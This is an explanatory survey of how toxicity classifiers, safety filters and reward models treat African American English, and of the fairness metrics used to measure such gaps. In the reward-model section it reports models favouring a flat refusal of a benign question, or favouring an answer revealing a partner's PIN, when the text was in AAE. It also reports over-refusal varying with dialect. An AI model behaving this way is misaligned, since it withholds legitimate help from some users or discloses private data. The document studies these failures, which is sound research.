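Crowdworkers labelled the Davidson and Founta datasets from the text alone, and 48% of those who worked on Founta were in Venezuela. Sap and colleagues found that the more a tweet resembled AAE, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in Davidson (a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) or "abusive" in Founta (0.35). They then removed the tweets containing each word in turn, to see if a single word was responsible. Almost all the correlations remained. The exception was Founta's "hateful" label, whose correlation with AAE fell from 0.14 to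 0.05 when they removed tweets containing the n-word in its -a spelling.

To test whether knowing a tweet's dialect changes how people judge it, the researchers gave 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowdworkers and collected five judgments per tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw the dialect that the detector had assigned to it, and the third saw the tweet with its author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table shows how often workers answered "yes", rather than "maybe" or "no", about AAE tweets.

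| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it be offensive to anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Is it offensive to you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the "tweet only" group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on what workers themselves found offensive.

Besides naming a dialect or a race, the instructions told workers that certain words, including the n-word with an -a ending, are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may have learned something from this or just followed the hint. Sap and colleagues add that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and about three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment had no reference labels from AAE speakers, so it can't show whether the informed judgments were more accurate or only more lenient. The result is still useful to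 developers because a few lines of instructions removed between a fifth and a third of the "yes" answers to the question about offending anyone.

If unfamiliarity with AAE explains the labels, Black annotators should judge AAE posts more mildly than white annotators do. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) expected this in *Annotators with Attitudes*, but when they asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE, Black and white participants did not differ reliably in how offensive they found the AAE posts. Participants who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs did rate those posts as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. They also rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a much stronger correlation of −0.57.

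The results were somewhat clearer in the paper's larger set of posts, where 173 people rated 571 posts. Of these, 270 were in AAE and could also contain swearing or slurs. Conservative annotators rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberal annotators did, and the difference in racism ratings was greater for posts with the n-word in its -a spelling. The paper's abstract presents the link between annotators' beliefs and their ratings of AAE alongside the link for anti-Black posts, but the evidence for AAE is much weaker.

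Five posts are too few to show whether race matters, and race only roughly indicates whether someone knows the dialect. Expertise in prejudice doesn't guarantee fair labels either. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the datasets that Davidson and colleagues examined, and a classifier trained on it labelled AAE tweets sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

### What classifiers learn from the labels

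When labels follow dialect, a classifier that reproduces them will look accurate. Sap and colleagues trained a neural network on the Davidson dataset and tested it on unseen tweets. It agreed with the labels on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so a developer who checked only accuracy would conclude that it worked better for AAE. But among tweets that annotators had not labelled "offensive", it gave that label to 46.3% of the AAE tweets and 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. Among tweets not labelled "abusive" in the Founta dataset, a classifier trained on that dataset gave that label to 26.0% of the AAE tweets and 4.5% of the white-aligned ones.

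These rates assume the annotators' labels are correct, and the AAE figure for the Davidson dataset is based on very few tweets. The researchers therefore also ran the classifiers on tweets not selected for offensive words. One set came from survey participants who had stated their own race, so it didn't require the dialect detector. The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset gave tweets by Black participants an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white participants. That gap is much smaller than the one between dialects, as expected if many Black users tweet mostly in standard English.

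To test whether the pattern was limited to one or two datasets, Davidson and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They then applied all five classifiers to 1.1 million tweets by users who mostly wrote in AAE and 14.5 million by users who mostly wrote in white-aligned English. The table shows how often each classifier applied one label from its dataset.

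| Dataset | Selection of tweets | Annotators | Label | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 17 terms | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Mostly the same search | Activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | Ten keywords and phrases | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
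| Founta | Random tweets plus Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

The classifiers applied nine of their 11 negative labels significantly more often to AAE tweets. One of the two exceptions was the racism label from the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which the classifier hardly ever used. Most of the racist examples in that dataset were anti-Muslim, so the classifier had little chance to learn about other kinds of racism.

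Nobody had labelled the tweets in the two pools, so these percentages are flag rates, not FPRs, and the gaps could partly reflect real differences in abuse. To partly control for such differences, the researchers compared tweets that contained the same word. Among tweets with the n-word in its -a spelling, most of the gaps shrank and some reversed. For example, the classifier trained on the Davidson dataset classified 57.8% of the AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on the Founta dataset classified AAE tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones.

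Much of the overall gap therefore seems to come from a few common words rather than from AAE grammar. With the Founta dataset, the classifier labeled over 90% of tweets with the -a spelling as hate speech, regardless of who wrote them, although Black Americans typically use that spelling innocuously. Treating every use of the word alike mainly affects AAE users, who used it 15 times as often as others in this comparison.

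### The same request in five dialects

All of these comparisons involve different tweets by different people. *Not Safe for All*, the 2026 audit of filters for image generators, instead compares versions of the same request. The researchers took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard English and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each one in AAE, Chicano English, Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. They then ran all the versions through three text filters.

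NSFW-T, a small open classifier from 2022, had an FPR on harmless prompts of 15.58% in standard English, 32.37% in AAE and 43.75% in Chicano English. The rate barely changed for Indian English and fell to 8.04% for Jamaican English, even though the Jamaican versions are among the furthest from standard English. Distance from standard English alone therefore does not explain the classifier's higher false positive rates.

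To test this more carefully, the researchers made a typo control. They deleted, swapped and replaced random letters in the standard prompt until it was as far from the original as the dialect version was. They measured this distance with CLIP, a model that turns text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The change from standard English to dialect is the raw shift. The *bias gap* is what remains after subtracting the effect of the typos:

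bias gap = (rate in dialect − rate in standard English) − (rate with typos − rate in standard English).

The table applies this to the FPR of NSFW-T, in percentage points.

| Dialect | Raw shift | Shift from typos | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | +16.79 | +0.03 | +16.76 |
| Chicano English | +28.17 | −0.12 | +28.29 |
| Singaporean English | +5.71 | +0.41 | +5.30 |
| Indian English | +0.12 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
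| Jamaican English | −7.54 | −0.14 | −7.40 |

The control changes almost nothing here, but it matters a great deal for LatentGuard, a filter that compares each prompt with a list of harmful concepts. Rewriting harmless prompts in AAE raised LatentGuard's FPR by 4.29 points, from 3.79% to 8.08%. Typos alone raised it by 3.09 points, which leaves a bias gap of only 1.20 points. Most of the increase may just reflect a filter that handles unfamiliar text poorly. AAE had a larger effect on harmful prompts, raising the share LatentGuard caught by 15.12 points. The researchers call this over-flagging too, but the filter was right to flag harmful prompts.

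OpenAI's moderation service mostly erred by missing harmful prompts, not by flagging harmless ones. It flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any dialect, but missed 70.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 73.1% in AAE and 74.6% in Jamaican English. These miss rates are high partly because the "harmful" prompts include requests for logos and cartoon characters, which a moderation service would not usually block. Typos also made the service miss more harmful prompts, so the bias gap for AAE is about two points. The service also caught fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in Standard German, and fewer in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

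The typo control is also imperfect because typos damage existing words, while the rewrites add new ones and change the tone. One original prompt lists "young boy midair on skateboard" and a "dynamic jump trick". The AAE version has him "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and its score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. The score of a prompt about a girl eating pizza rose from 0.07 to 0.90 in "Chicano English", largely through spellings such as "lil", "sittin" and "lookin", which informal writers of many backgrounds use. NSFW-T may be reacting to casual English in general. Casual rewrites without dialect features would be a better control.

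The researchers checked that the rewrites kept their meaning. A different language model translated them back into standard English, and an automated judge found the same content in 98.5% of pairs. But no native speakers checked whether the rewrites sounded like something a real person would type, and the researchers say the prompts do not represent any community. It is hard to know which way this distorts the results. According to earlier work cited in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), machine-written AAE understates the effects of real dialect. But a rewrite that puts several markers in every sentence could exaggerate those effects.

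Unfiltered image generators produced about equally harmful pictures from all the dialects, so the differences arise when software processes the text. A retraining experiment in the same audit suggests that they occur because the training data contains too little dialect.

### Filtered training data and reward models

A classifier that over-flags AAE can also do harm outside content moderation. Companies use toxicity classifiers to filter the text they train language models on, which removes harmless AAE documents that score too high. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites *Data Caricatures* (2025) as finding that automated quality and toxicity filters disproportionately remove AAE, and that AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections.

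Toxicity filters probably explain only part of that scarcity. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 harmless documents in AAE and 99,000 others, and a company removes whatever a classifier flags. At the error rates Sap and colleagues measured on the Founta dataset, 26.0% and 4.5%, the company would keep 740 AAE documents and about 94,500 others. The share of AAE would fall from 1% to 0.78%. That loss matters, but AAE must also have been rare in the collected text, or other filters must have removed much more of it. The company could then build its next safety classifier on a language model trained on little AAE, which would make the original problem harder to correct.

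Dialect can also affect how a chatbot learns to behave. Developers often train a reward model, which scores possible answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models in *Rejected Dialects*. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE grammar and spelling. A reward model was correct if it gave the better answer the higher score. All 17 were correct less often on the AAE versions, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

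Some of the mistakes concerned safety. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored a refusal higher, but for "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored an answer that gave a PIN higher. Another model made the opposite mistake on a question about where to have a sick dog put down. In standard English, it gave the higher score to a sympathetic answer that suggested seeing a vet, but when the answers were in AAE, it gave the higher score to a flat refusal. Mire and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they can't be used to estimate how common such reversals are.

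The models also scored AAE answers lower than the same answers in standard English, even when the prompt was in AAE. A chatbot trained on those scores would learn to reply in standard English. Some users may prefer that. In an earlier study the researchers cite, AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

The most informative result comes from human-written text. The researchers also scored 2,365 pairs of real AAE texts, mostly tweets, and human translations into standard English. Six models significantly preferred standard English, nine preferred AAE, and two had no clear preference. These texts weren't a fair test of reward models either, because they had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot answers. But every model had preferred standard English on the machine-converted text, and that preference largely disappeared on real AAE.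 Clumsy conversion may be part of the reason. In earlier work, AAE-speaking students rated the output of the spelling rules 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Clumsy conversion could also explain the drop in accuracy, and a typo control would help test this.

### Tests on naturally written AAE

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested guard models on naturally written AAE. The strongest evidence of over-flagging comes from classifiers trained on Twitter data around 2019, and the recent audit of image filters used machine-written prompts. Neither shows how often a model such as Llama Guard flags a harmless request from someone who writes in AAE.

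Evidence from general-purpose language models does not fill the gap, because their behaviour varies with the task. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models on real tweets. All six tended to favour standard English continuations even after a passage in AAE, most strongly after double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Translating the tweets into standard English changed the sentiment label of 15% to 53% of them, depending on the model and the test. Haq and Saldías gave two open models more than 2,000 writing tasks on sensitive subjects such as race and religion. Refusals fell almost to zero when the instruction was in AAE, but rose when a user stated in standard English that he was Black. The researchers wrote the AAE instruction themselves, as a single sentence beginning "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so its breezy tone may have mattered as much as its dialect.

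A proper test is now possible because the 2026 study of real tweets includes 17,479 tweets, each paired with a machine translation into standard English. Three native speakers checked a sample of 2,000, and all three agreed on whether the meaning had survived in 91.3% of cases. Anyone could run a guard model on both versions and count how often it flags only the AAE version. Calculating FPRs would also require people who know the dialect to judge which tweets are harmless.

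## How disparity between groups is measured

A tester who has the FPR and FNR for every group still needs a way to compare them. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) compares 22 measures collected from 146 papers on bias in language software. Some measures compare a classifier's errors on texts about different groups. Others compare the scores it gives to texts that differ only in the group they mention. A classifier can look fair on one measure and unfair on another, so a claim that it has become fairer means little without the name of the measure.

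### Gaps in error rates

The simplest measure is the difference between two groups' FPRs, or between their FNRs. In the invented example from the first section, the FPR was 2.5% for group A and 10% for group B, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The FNR was 30 points higher for group A.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalised odds, which requires false positive rates (FPRs) and false negative rates to be equal across groups. It also proposed a weaker standard, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who deserve the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In moderation, the better outcome is that a text stays up, so equal opportunity means equal FPRs.

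With more than two groups, researchers often want one figure for all of them. Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps:

FPR equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|.

Here FPR is the rate for the whole test set, FPR*ₜ* is the rate for texts containing identity term *t*, and the sum runs over all the terms. The same formula works for FNR. In the invented example, the overall FPR is 6.25%, so the sum is 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.5 percentage points.

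The sum grows with the number of groups. If the test had two more groups with the same rates as A and B, the sum would double to 15 points, although the classifier would treat nobody worse. The sum can also be hard to interpret. Dixon and colleagues report a total of 74.13 for their original classifier, but fifty gaps between rates from 0 to 1 can't add up to more than 50. The total must therefore either be in percentage points, which would make the average gap per term about 1.5 points, or cover all ten training runs, which would make it about 15 points.

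Dividing by the number of groups, as Czarnowska and colleagues recommend, solves this problem, but the result still hides differences between groups. Suppose the FPR is 5% for nine groups of equal size and 45% for a tenth. The overall FPR is 9%, and the groups differ from it by an average of only 7.2 points, although the classifier is nine times as likely to flag harmless text about the tenth group as about any other. Czarnowska and colleagues advise researchers to publish each group's result whenever possible.

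Gaps in error rates also depend on the threshold. The first section described a classifier that scored every text about group B 0.2 higher than the matching text about group A. At a threshold of 0.55, it makes no mistakes about either group. It flags one of the three harmless texts about group B at 0.5 and two at 0.4, but no harmless texts about group A at either threshold. The FPR gap is therefore 0, 33 or 67 percentage points, and each customer of a moderation service may set a different threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the FPR and FNR were equal on ordinary comments, which is reasonable for research, but few platforms would choose their threshold that way.

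Even at a fixed threshold, a gap in error rates between groups doesn't show what caused it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that attributing the gap to the classifier requires assuming that the labels are right and that the texts about each group are equally hard to judge. Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that two situations can produce identical statistics for labels, groups and decisions even though one seems fair and the other doesn't. No measure that uses only those statistics can distinguish them.

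### The ratio of flag rates

Disparate impact compares how often a classifier flags texts about each group, whether or not they are harmful:

disparate impact ratio = lower flag rate / higher flag rate.

The ratio of two groups' flag rates is 1 when the rates are equal. Many people use a cut-off of 0.8, which comes from the "80% rule" in the legal literature. The ratio needs no labels, so researchers can calculate it for millions of ordinary posts.

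The invented classifier flags 14% of texts about group A and 26% about group B, a ratio of 0.54, which is well below the cut-off. But lawyers developed the rule for benefits such as jobs, and the benefit here is having a text left up. The classifier leaves up 86% of texts about group A and 74% about group B, a ratio of 0.86, which passes. Anyone who reports this measure for a safety classifier should therefore state which outcome they compared.

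The ratio's main weakness is that it doesn't measure whether the flags are correct. A classifier would get a perfect score if it flagged exactly the harmful 20% of texts about one group and a random 20% of texts about another. A classifier that made no mistakes would get only 0.33 if 10% of the texts about one group and 30% of those about the other were harmful.

Ratios of error rates can exaggerate tiny differences between low rates, as the earlier "speech suppression" ratio can. They can also make a serious difference between high rates look small. For example, FPRs of 90% and 99% have a ratio of only 1.1, but the classifier lets through 10% of the harmless texts about one group and 1% of those about the other.

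### Measures that need no threshold

Because customers choose their own thresholds, researchers have looked for measures that use the scores directly. The AUC within each group can't show that a classifier scores everything about one group too high. In an invented example by Dixon and colleagues, comments containing "short" score much higher than those containing "tall" or "average", yet the AUC within each set of comments is 0.93.

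Their solution was the pinned AUC. The tester mixes the texts about a group with an equally large random sample from the whole dataset, and calculates the AUC of the mixture:

pinned AUC*₉* = AUC(sample of *D₉* + equally large sample of *D*),

where *D* is the whole dataset and *D₉* is the part about the group. If harmless texts about the group outscore harmful texts about other groups, the value falls. In the invented example it is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two words.

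The same team later found a serious fault in this measure. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) tested an early version of Perspective's toxicity model on template sentences, half of them toxic. When they removed half of the harmless sentences containing "gay" and retested the same model, its pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

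This happens because the pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. Each compares harmful texts with harmless ones, and the four differ in whether each side comes from the group or from the general sample. Each AUC is weighted by its share of all the pairs, which is 25% when the data is balanced. The model did poorly on pairs that matched a harmless "gay" sentence with a harmful sentence from the general sample, where its AUC was only 0.57. Removing half of the harmless "gay" sentences cut the weight of those pairs to about 17%, so the average rose.

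Real data almost never has the same share of harmful text for every group, so the team stopped recommending the measure. Hartmann and colleagues still used it to audit commercial services and call it the most reliable threshold-free measure of differences between groups. That seems too generous, since its inventors replaced it. But the audit's datasets had equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts about each group, so this fault should not have distorted its results.

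*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) reports the parts separately instead of averaging them. In the paper, "background" texts are those that don't mention the group, "positive" texts are harmful, and "negative" texts are harmless.

| Measure | Harmful texts | Harmless texts | Meaning of a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
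| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The classifier confuses harmful and harmless text about the group |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Background | About the group | Harmless text about the group scores too high, so over-flagging is likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | About the group | Background | Harmful text about the group scores too low, so missed harm is likely |

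Each figure is the probability that the classifier gives a random harmful text from the second column a higher score than a random harmless text from the third. These figures don't change systematically when a dataset contains more harmful text about one group than another.

For the word "gay", Perspective's first toxicity model had a subgroup AUC of 0.98, a BPSN AUC of 0.57 and a BNSP AUC of 1.00. It could tell toxic from harmless sentences about gay people, and it rarely scored the toxic ones too low. But it scored many of the harmless ones higher than toxic sentences about other people. For "homosexual", the BPSN AUC was only 0.43. A harmless sentence containing that word outscored a toxic sentence without it 57% of the time, so no single threshold could have separated the two well. Jigsaw trained the sixth version with extra harmless text, and its BPSN AUC was 0.84 for "gay" and 0.91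 for "homosexual".

Even these three measures miss smaller shifts. The classifier that scores texts about group B 0.2 too high gets a perfect 1 on all of them. To detect such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap (AEG):

AEG = P(text about the group outscores background text) − ½.

The tester calculates the AEG once for harmful texts and once for harmless ones. A value of 0 means no overall shift in scores, and 0.5 means that every text about the group scores higher than every background text with the same label. For the harmless texts about group B, the AEG is 0.44.

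The researchers tried all the measures on simulated scores with known faults.

| Scores for the group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | AEG, harmful | AEG, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly too high | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Much too high | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Much too low | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Harmful and harmless texts too close together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
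| More spread out, but with the same averages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

None of the measures detects the last fault, although a platform with an unusually high or low threshold would make more mistakes about that group than about others.

Perspective's improvement between the two versions looks small when measured by the AEG, which only fell from 0.48 to 0.47 for harmless sentences containing "gay". Even in the later version, such a sentence outscored a harmless sentence without the word 97% of the time. Retraining had lowered the scores of harmless "gay" sentences enough to put most of them below toxic sentences, but not below most other harmless ones. The AEG doesn't measure how large the difference in scores is. If every harmless text about one group scored 0.10 and every harmless text about another scored 0.11, the AEG would be at its maximum of 0.5, though the difference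 would rarely matter.

Borkan and colleagues also applied the measures to real comments, after crowdworkers had labelled 450,000 of them for the identities they mentioned. The model showed more bias on the real comments than on the template sentences. The later version of the model was fairer on comments of under 100 characters, which the retraining had targeted, but the results for comments of all lengths changed much less.

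Researchers often average these measures over identity terms, as *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) does. Like averaging FPR gaps, this can hide a poor score on one term. If one term has a BPSN AUC of 0.43 and nineteen others have 1.00, the average is 0.97.

### Comparing texts that differ only in the group

Counterfactual measures, like the word-swap tests described earlier, don't require the texts about each group to be equally hard to judge. Garg and colleagues measure how much a classifier's score changes when they swap identity terms. For a text *x*, the counterfactual token-fairness gap is

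gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| over all swapped versions *x′*,

where *f* is the classifier's score. They then average the gap over all texts that contain an identity term. To keep the swaps sensible, they used texts of at most ten words or word-like units.

Some pairs should not get equal scores. People often use "That's so gay" as an insult, but hardly anyone uses "That's so straight" that way. A classifier that gave both the same score would be wrong about at least one of them, yet the gap between its scores would be zero. Garg and colleagues call these pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected fewer of them among harmless texts than among toxic ones, so they measured the gap separately for each and focused on the harmless texts.

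The flip rate applies the same idea to decisions instead of scores:

flip rate = pairs in which the decision changes / all counterfactual pairs.

It is easy to understand and closely related to what users experience, but it depends on the threshold. Sturman and colleagues therefore use the average counterfactual variance (ACV), which they describe as a threshold-free version of the flip rate. They calculate the variance of the scores within each counterfactual set, and average it over all *N* sets:

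ACV = (1/*N*) × Σ Var(*Cᵢ*),

where *Cᵢ* contains the scores for set *i*. The variance is the average squared distance from the set's mean.

Sturman and colleagues show two pairs of harmless requests, with the hate scores their ensemble gave them before and after it was retrained to reduce bias. The requests in one pair ask for a funny meme celebrating a group's culture, and those in the other ask for a textbook chapter on how humour helps members of a group cope with stress.

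| Request | Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meme | Jewish | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Meme | Catholic | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Textbook chapter | Black | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Textbook chapter | Caucasian | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Before retraining, the two scores for the meme were each 0.185 from their mean of 0.205, so their variance was 0.185², or about 0.034. The scores for the textbook chapter were also 0.37 apart, so their variance was the same and the ACV was 0.034. After retraining, the variance was 0.000025 for the meme and 0.0016 for the chapter, and the ACV was about 0.0008.

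At a threshold of 0.5, the flip rate is zero before and after, because no request scores high enough for the ensemble to flag it. At 0.3, the flip rate falls from 100% to zero. The ACV detects a difference that matters to a customer with a strict threshold but not to one with a lenient threshold.

A percentage drop in ACV can exaggerate how much the gaps between paired scores shrank, because the formula squares the distances. In the example, the ACV fell by 98%, but the average gap fell by 88%, from 0.37 to 0.045. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, a two-thirds reduction in ACV would mean the gaps were only 42% smaller. Halving every score and the threshold would also cut the ACV by three quarters without changing any decision.

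The variance also depends on the number of subgroups in a set. Sturman and colleagues use two subgroups for sexual orientation and seven for religion. If one text in a pair scores 0.7 and the other scores 0, the variance is about 0.12. If one text in a set of seven scores 0.7 and the other six score 0, the variance is 0.06. The classifier penalises one group by the same amount in both cases, so a lower ACV for religion than for sexual orientation wouldn't prove that the classifier treats religions more equally.

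A low variance can also mean that the classifier performs equally badly for every group. Garg and colleagues report scores for the sentence "Some people are ..." from an ordinary classifier and several modified ones. In one of these, every identity term is replaced with the same placeholder. Another is penalized in training when sentences that differ only in their identity terms get different scores. The lower rows of the table are calculated from the scores, using a threshold of 0.5.

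| | Original | Placeholder | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "gay" | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "straight" | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| "Jewish" | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| "Muslim" | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Token-fairness gap | 0.51 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Flip rate | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| ACV | 0.12 | 0 | 0.00002 |
| FPR | 25% | 100% | 0% |

The placeholder classifier is perfectly fair by all three counterfactual measures, but it flags all four harmless sentences, whereas the original flags only one. The penalty classifier is almost as consistent and flags none of them. A counterfactual measure should therefore be reported with an error rate or an average score.

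Sturman and colleagues use sliced averages (SA) for this. An SA is the mean score of the texts about one subgroup that have the same true label:

SA(*s* | label) = sum of the scores of texts about *s* with that label / number of those texts.

A low SA is good for harmless texts and a high SA is good for harmful ones. The SA also shows which subgroup scores too high or too low. The ACV can't do this because variance doesn't distinguish scores above the mean from scores below it. In the table above, the placeholder lowers the SA for harmless text about gay people from 0.98 to 0.61 and raises it for harmless text about straight people from 0.02 to 0.61.

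Two groups can have the same average score but different false positive rates. Suppose all harmless texts about one group score 0.3, while half of those about another score 0 and half score 0.6. The SA is 0.3 for both groups, but at a threshold of 0.5 the FPR is zero for the first group and 50% for the second. Sturman and colleagues recommend their two measures mainly for comparing models, and suggest using ordinary error rates when the threshold is known.

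Equal error rates don't guarantee counterfactual fairness either. Suppose that in a test set, every harmless text about Christians describes a church service and every harmless text about Muslims describes a wedding. A classifier could classify all of these texts correctly and still flag a sentence about a Muslim church organist or a Christian wedding. Garg and colleagues saw a related conflict in their experiments, where using the placeholder reduced the average FPR gap between identity terms from 8.4 to 3.9 points but increased the gap in the share of toxic comments caught from 8.2 to 11.4 points.

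Every measure misses some disparities, so Czarnowska and colleagues suggest reporting at least one measure based on decisions and one based on scores. For over-flagging, each group's FPR at the threshold in use, plus the ACV or the token-fairness gap, would cover most of what a developer needs to know.

### Why the measures conflict

Some conflicts between measures would remain even with perfect labels and unlimited test data. A platform might reasonably want a classifier to catch the same share of the harmful texts about every group, and want its flags to be equally reliable for every group. The share caught is the true positive rate (TPR), which is 1 minus the FNR. The share of flagged texts that are harmful is the positive predictive value (PPV). If *p* is the share of a group's texts that are harmful, then

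FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to show that groups with equal PPVs but different values of *p* can't also have equal FPRs and equal FNRs unless the classifier makes no false positives. For example, suppose the TPR and PPV are both 80% for two groups, C and D, but 10% of the texts about group C and 30% of those about group D are harmful.

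| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful texts | 100 | 300 |
| Harmful texts flagged | 80 | 240 |
| All texts flagged | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless texts | 900 | 700 |
| FPR | 2.2% | 8.6% |

Group D receives more abuse, so the classifier makes more correct flags for it. If a fifth of all flags are mistakes, the classifier also makes more mistakes for group D, and it makes them on a smaller number of harmless texts, which raises the group's FPR. To match group C's FPR while still catching 240 harmful texts, the classifier could make only about 16 false positives for group D. About 94% of its flags for group D would then be correct, compared with 80% for group C. A developer who can't make the classifier that accurate could raise the threshold for group D, but the classifier would then miss more of the abuse aimed at that group.

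Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to have unequal error rates.

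Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Their three conditions are that scores are well calibrated within each group, that harmless cases have the same average score in each group, and that harmful cases do too. The last two conditions are the same as equal SAs. All three can hold only if the classifier predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of harmful cases. They can hold approximately only if one of those situations is approximately true.

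Rates of abuse differ widely between groups in real data. Of the comments Borkan and colleagues collected, 8% were toxic overall, compared with 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. If a classifier had a TPR and PPV of 80% in both cases, its FPR would be 1.7% for all comments and 7.9% for those that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

Some of the FPR gap in an audit may therefore come from differences in how much abuse each group receives. That doesn't excuse the gap, because harmless comments are still removed, and a platform can decide that equal FPRs matter more than equally reliable flags. Differences in abuse also can't justify scoring "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, because both sentences are harmless on their face.

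A more accurate classifier makes the conflict less severe. If the TPR and PPV for groups C and D both rose from 80% to 95%, the FPRs would fall to 0.6% and 2.1%. The gap would shrink from 6.3 percentage points to 1.6, but harmless text about group D would still be 3.9 times as likely to be flagged as harmless text about group C. A developer could therefore report a large improvement by using the gap, even though the ratio had not changed.

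## Fairness constraints on a single classifier

A developer who has measured a disparity can try to reduce it with a fairness constraint, which is a limit or penalty on differences between groups. The developer can apply it to the training data, the loss function, or the scores of a finished classifier. Customers of commercial moderation services can usually apply it only to the scores.

### Balancing and augmenting the data

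Dixon and colleagues balanced their data by adding harmless passages that contained identity terms. Sturman and colleagues retrained their ensemble using fair data reweighting, which resamples the training data to give more weight to subgroups with larger errors.

In counterfactual augmentation, the developer copies each comment that names a group, swaps in the name of another group, and keeps the same label. In the invented collection used earlier, "gay" appeared in 30 toxic and 20 harmless comments, and "straight" in 5 toxic and 45 harmless ones. If no comment contains both words, each word appears in 35 toxic and 65 harmless comments after augmentation. The score of "Some people are gay" falls from 60% to 35%, but the score of "Some people are straight" rises from 10% to 35%. Augmentation spreads the association with abuse evenly across both words without removing it, whereas adding 250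 harmless comments lowered the score of "Some people are gay" to 10%.

Copied labels can also be wrong. If "That's so gay" is in the data as an insult, augmentation adds "That's so straight" and labels it toxic too.

A cruder method, blindness, replaces group names with the placeholder described in the previous section. The classifier then can't react to the name, but it can still react to words associated with it. For example, "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple" still differ after the replacement because "church" and "temple" remain.

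### Penalising a change of score when the name changes

Counterfactual logit pairing puts the constraint into the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. A logit is a score *p* rewritten as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). For each training comment *x*, the algorithm makes a version *x′* with randomly swapped identity terms, and adds a penalty if the two logits differ:

total loss = Σ *J*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ Σ |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)|.

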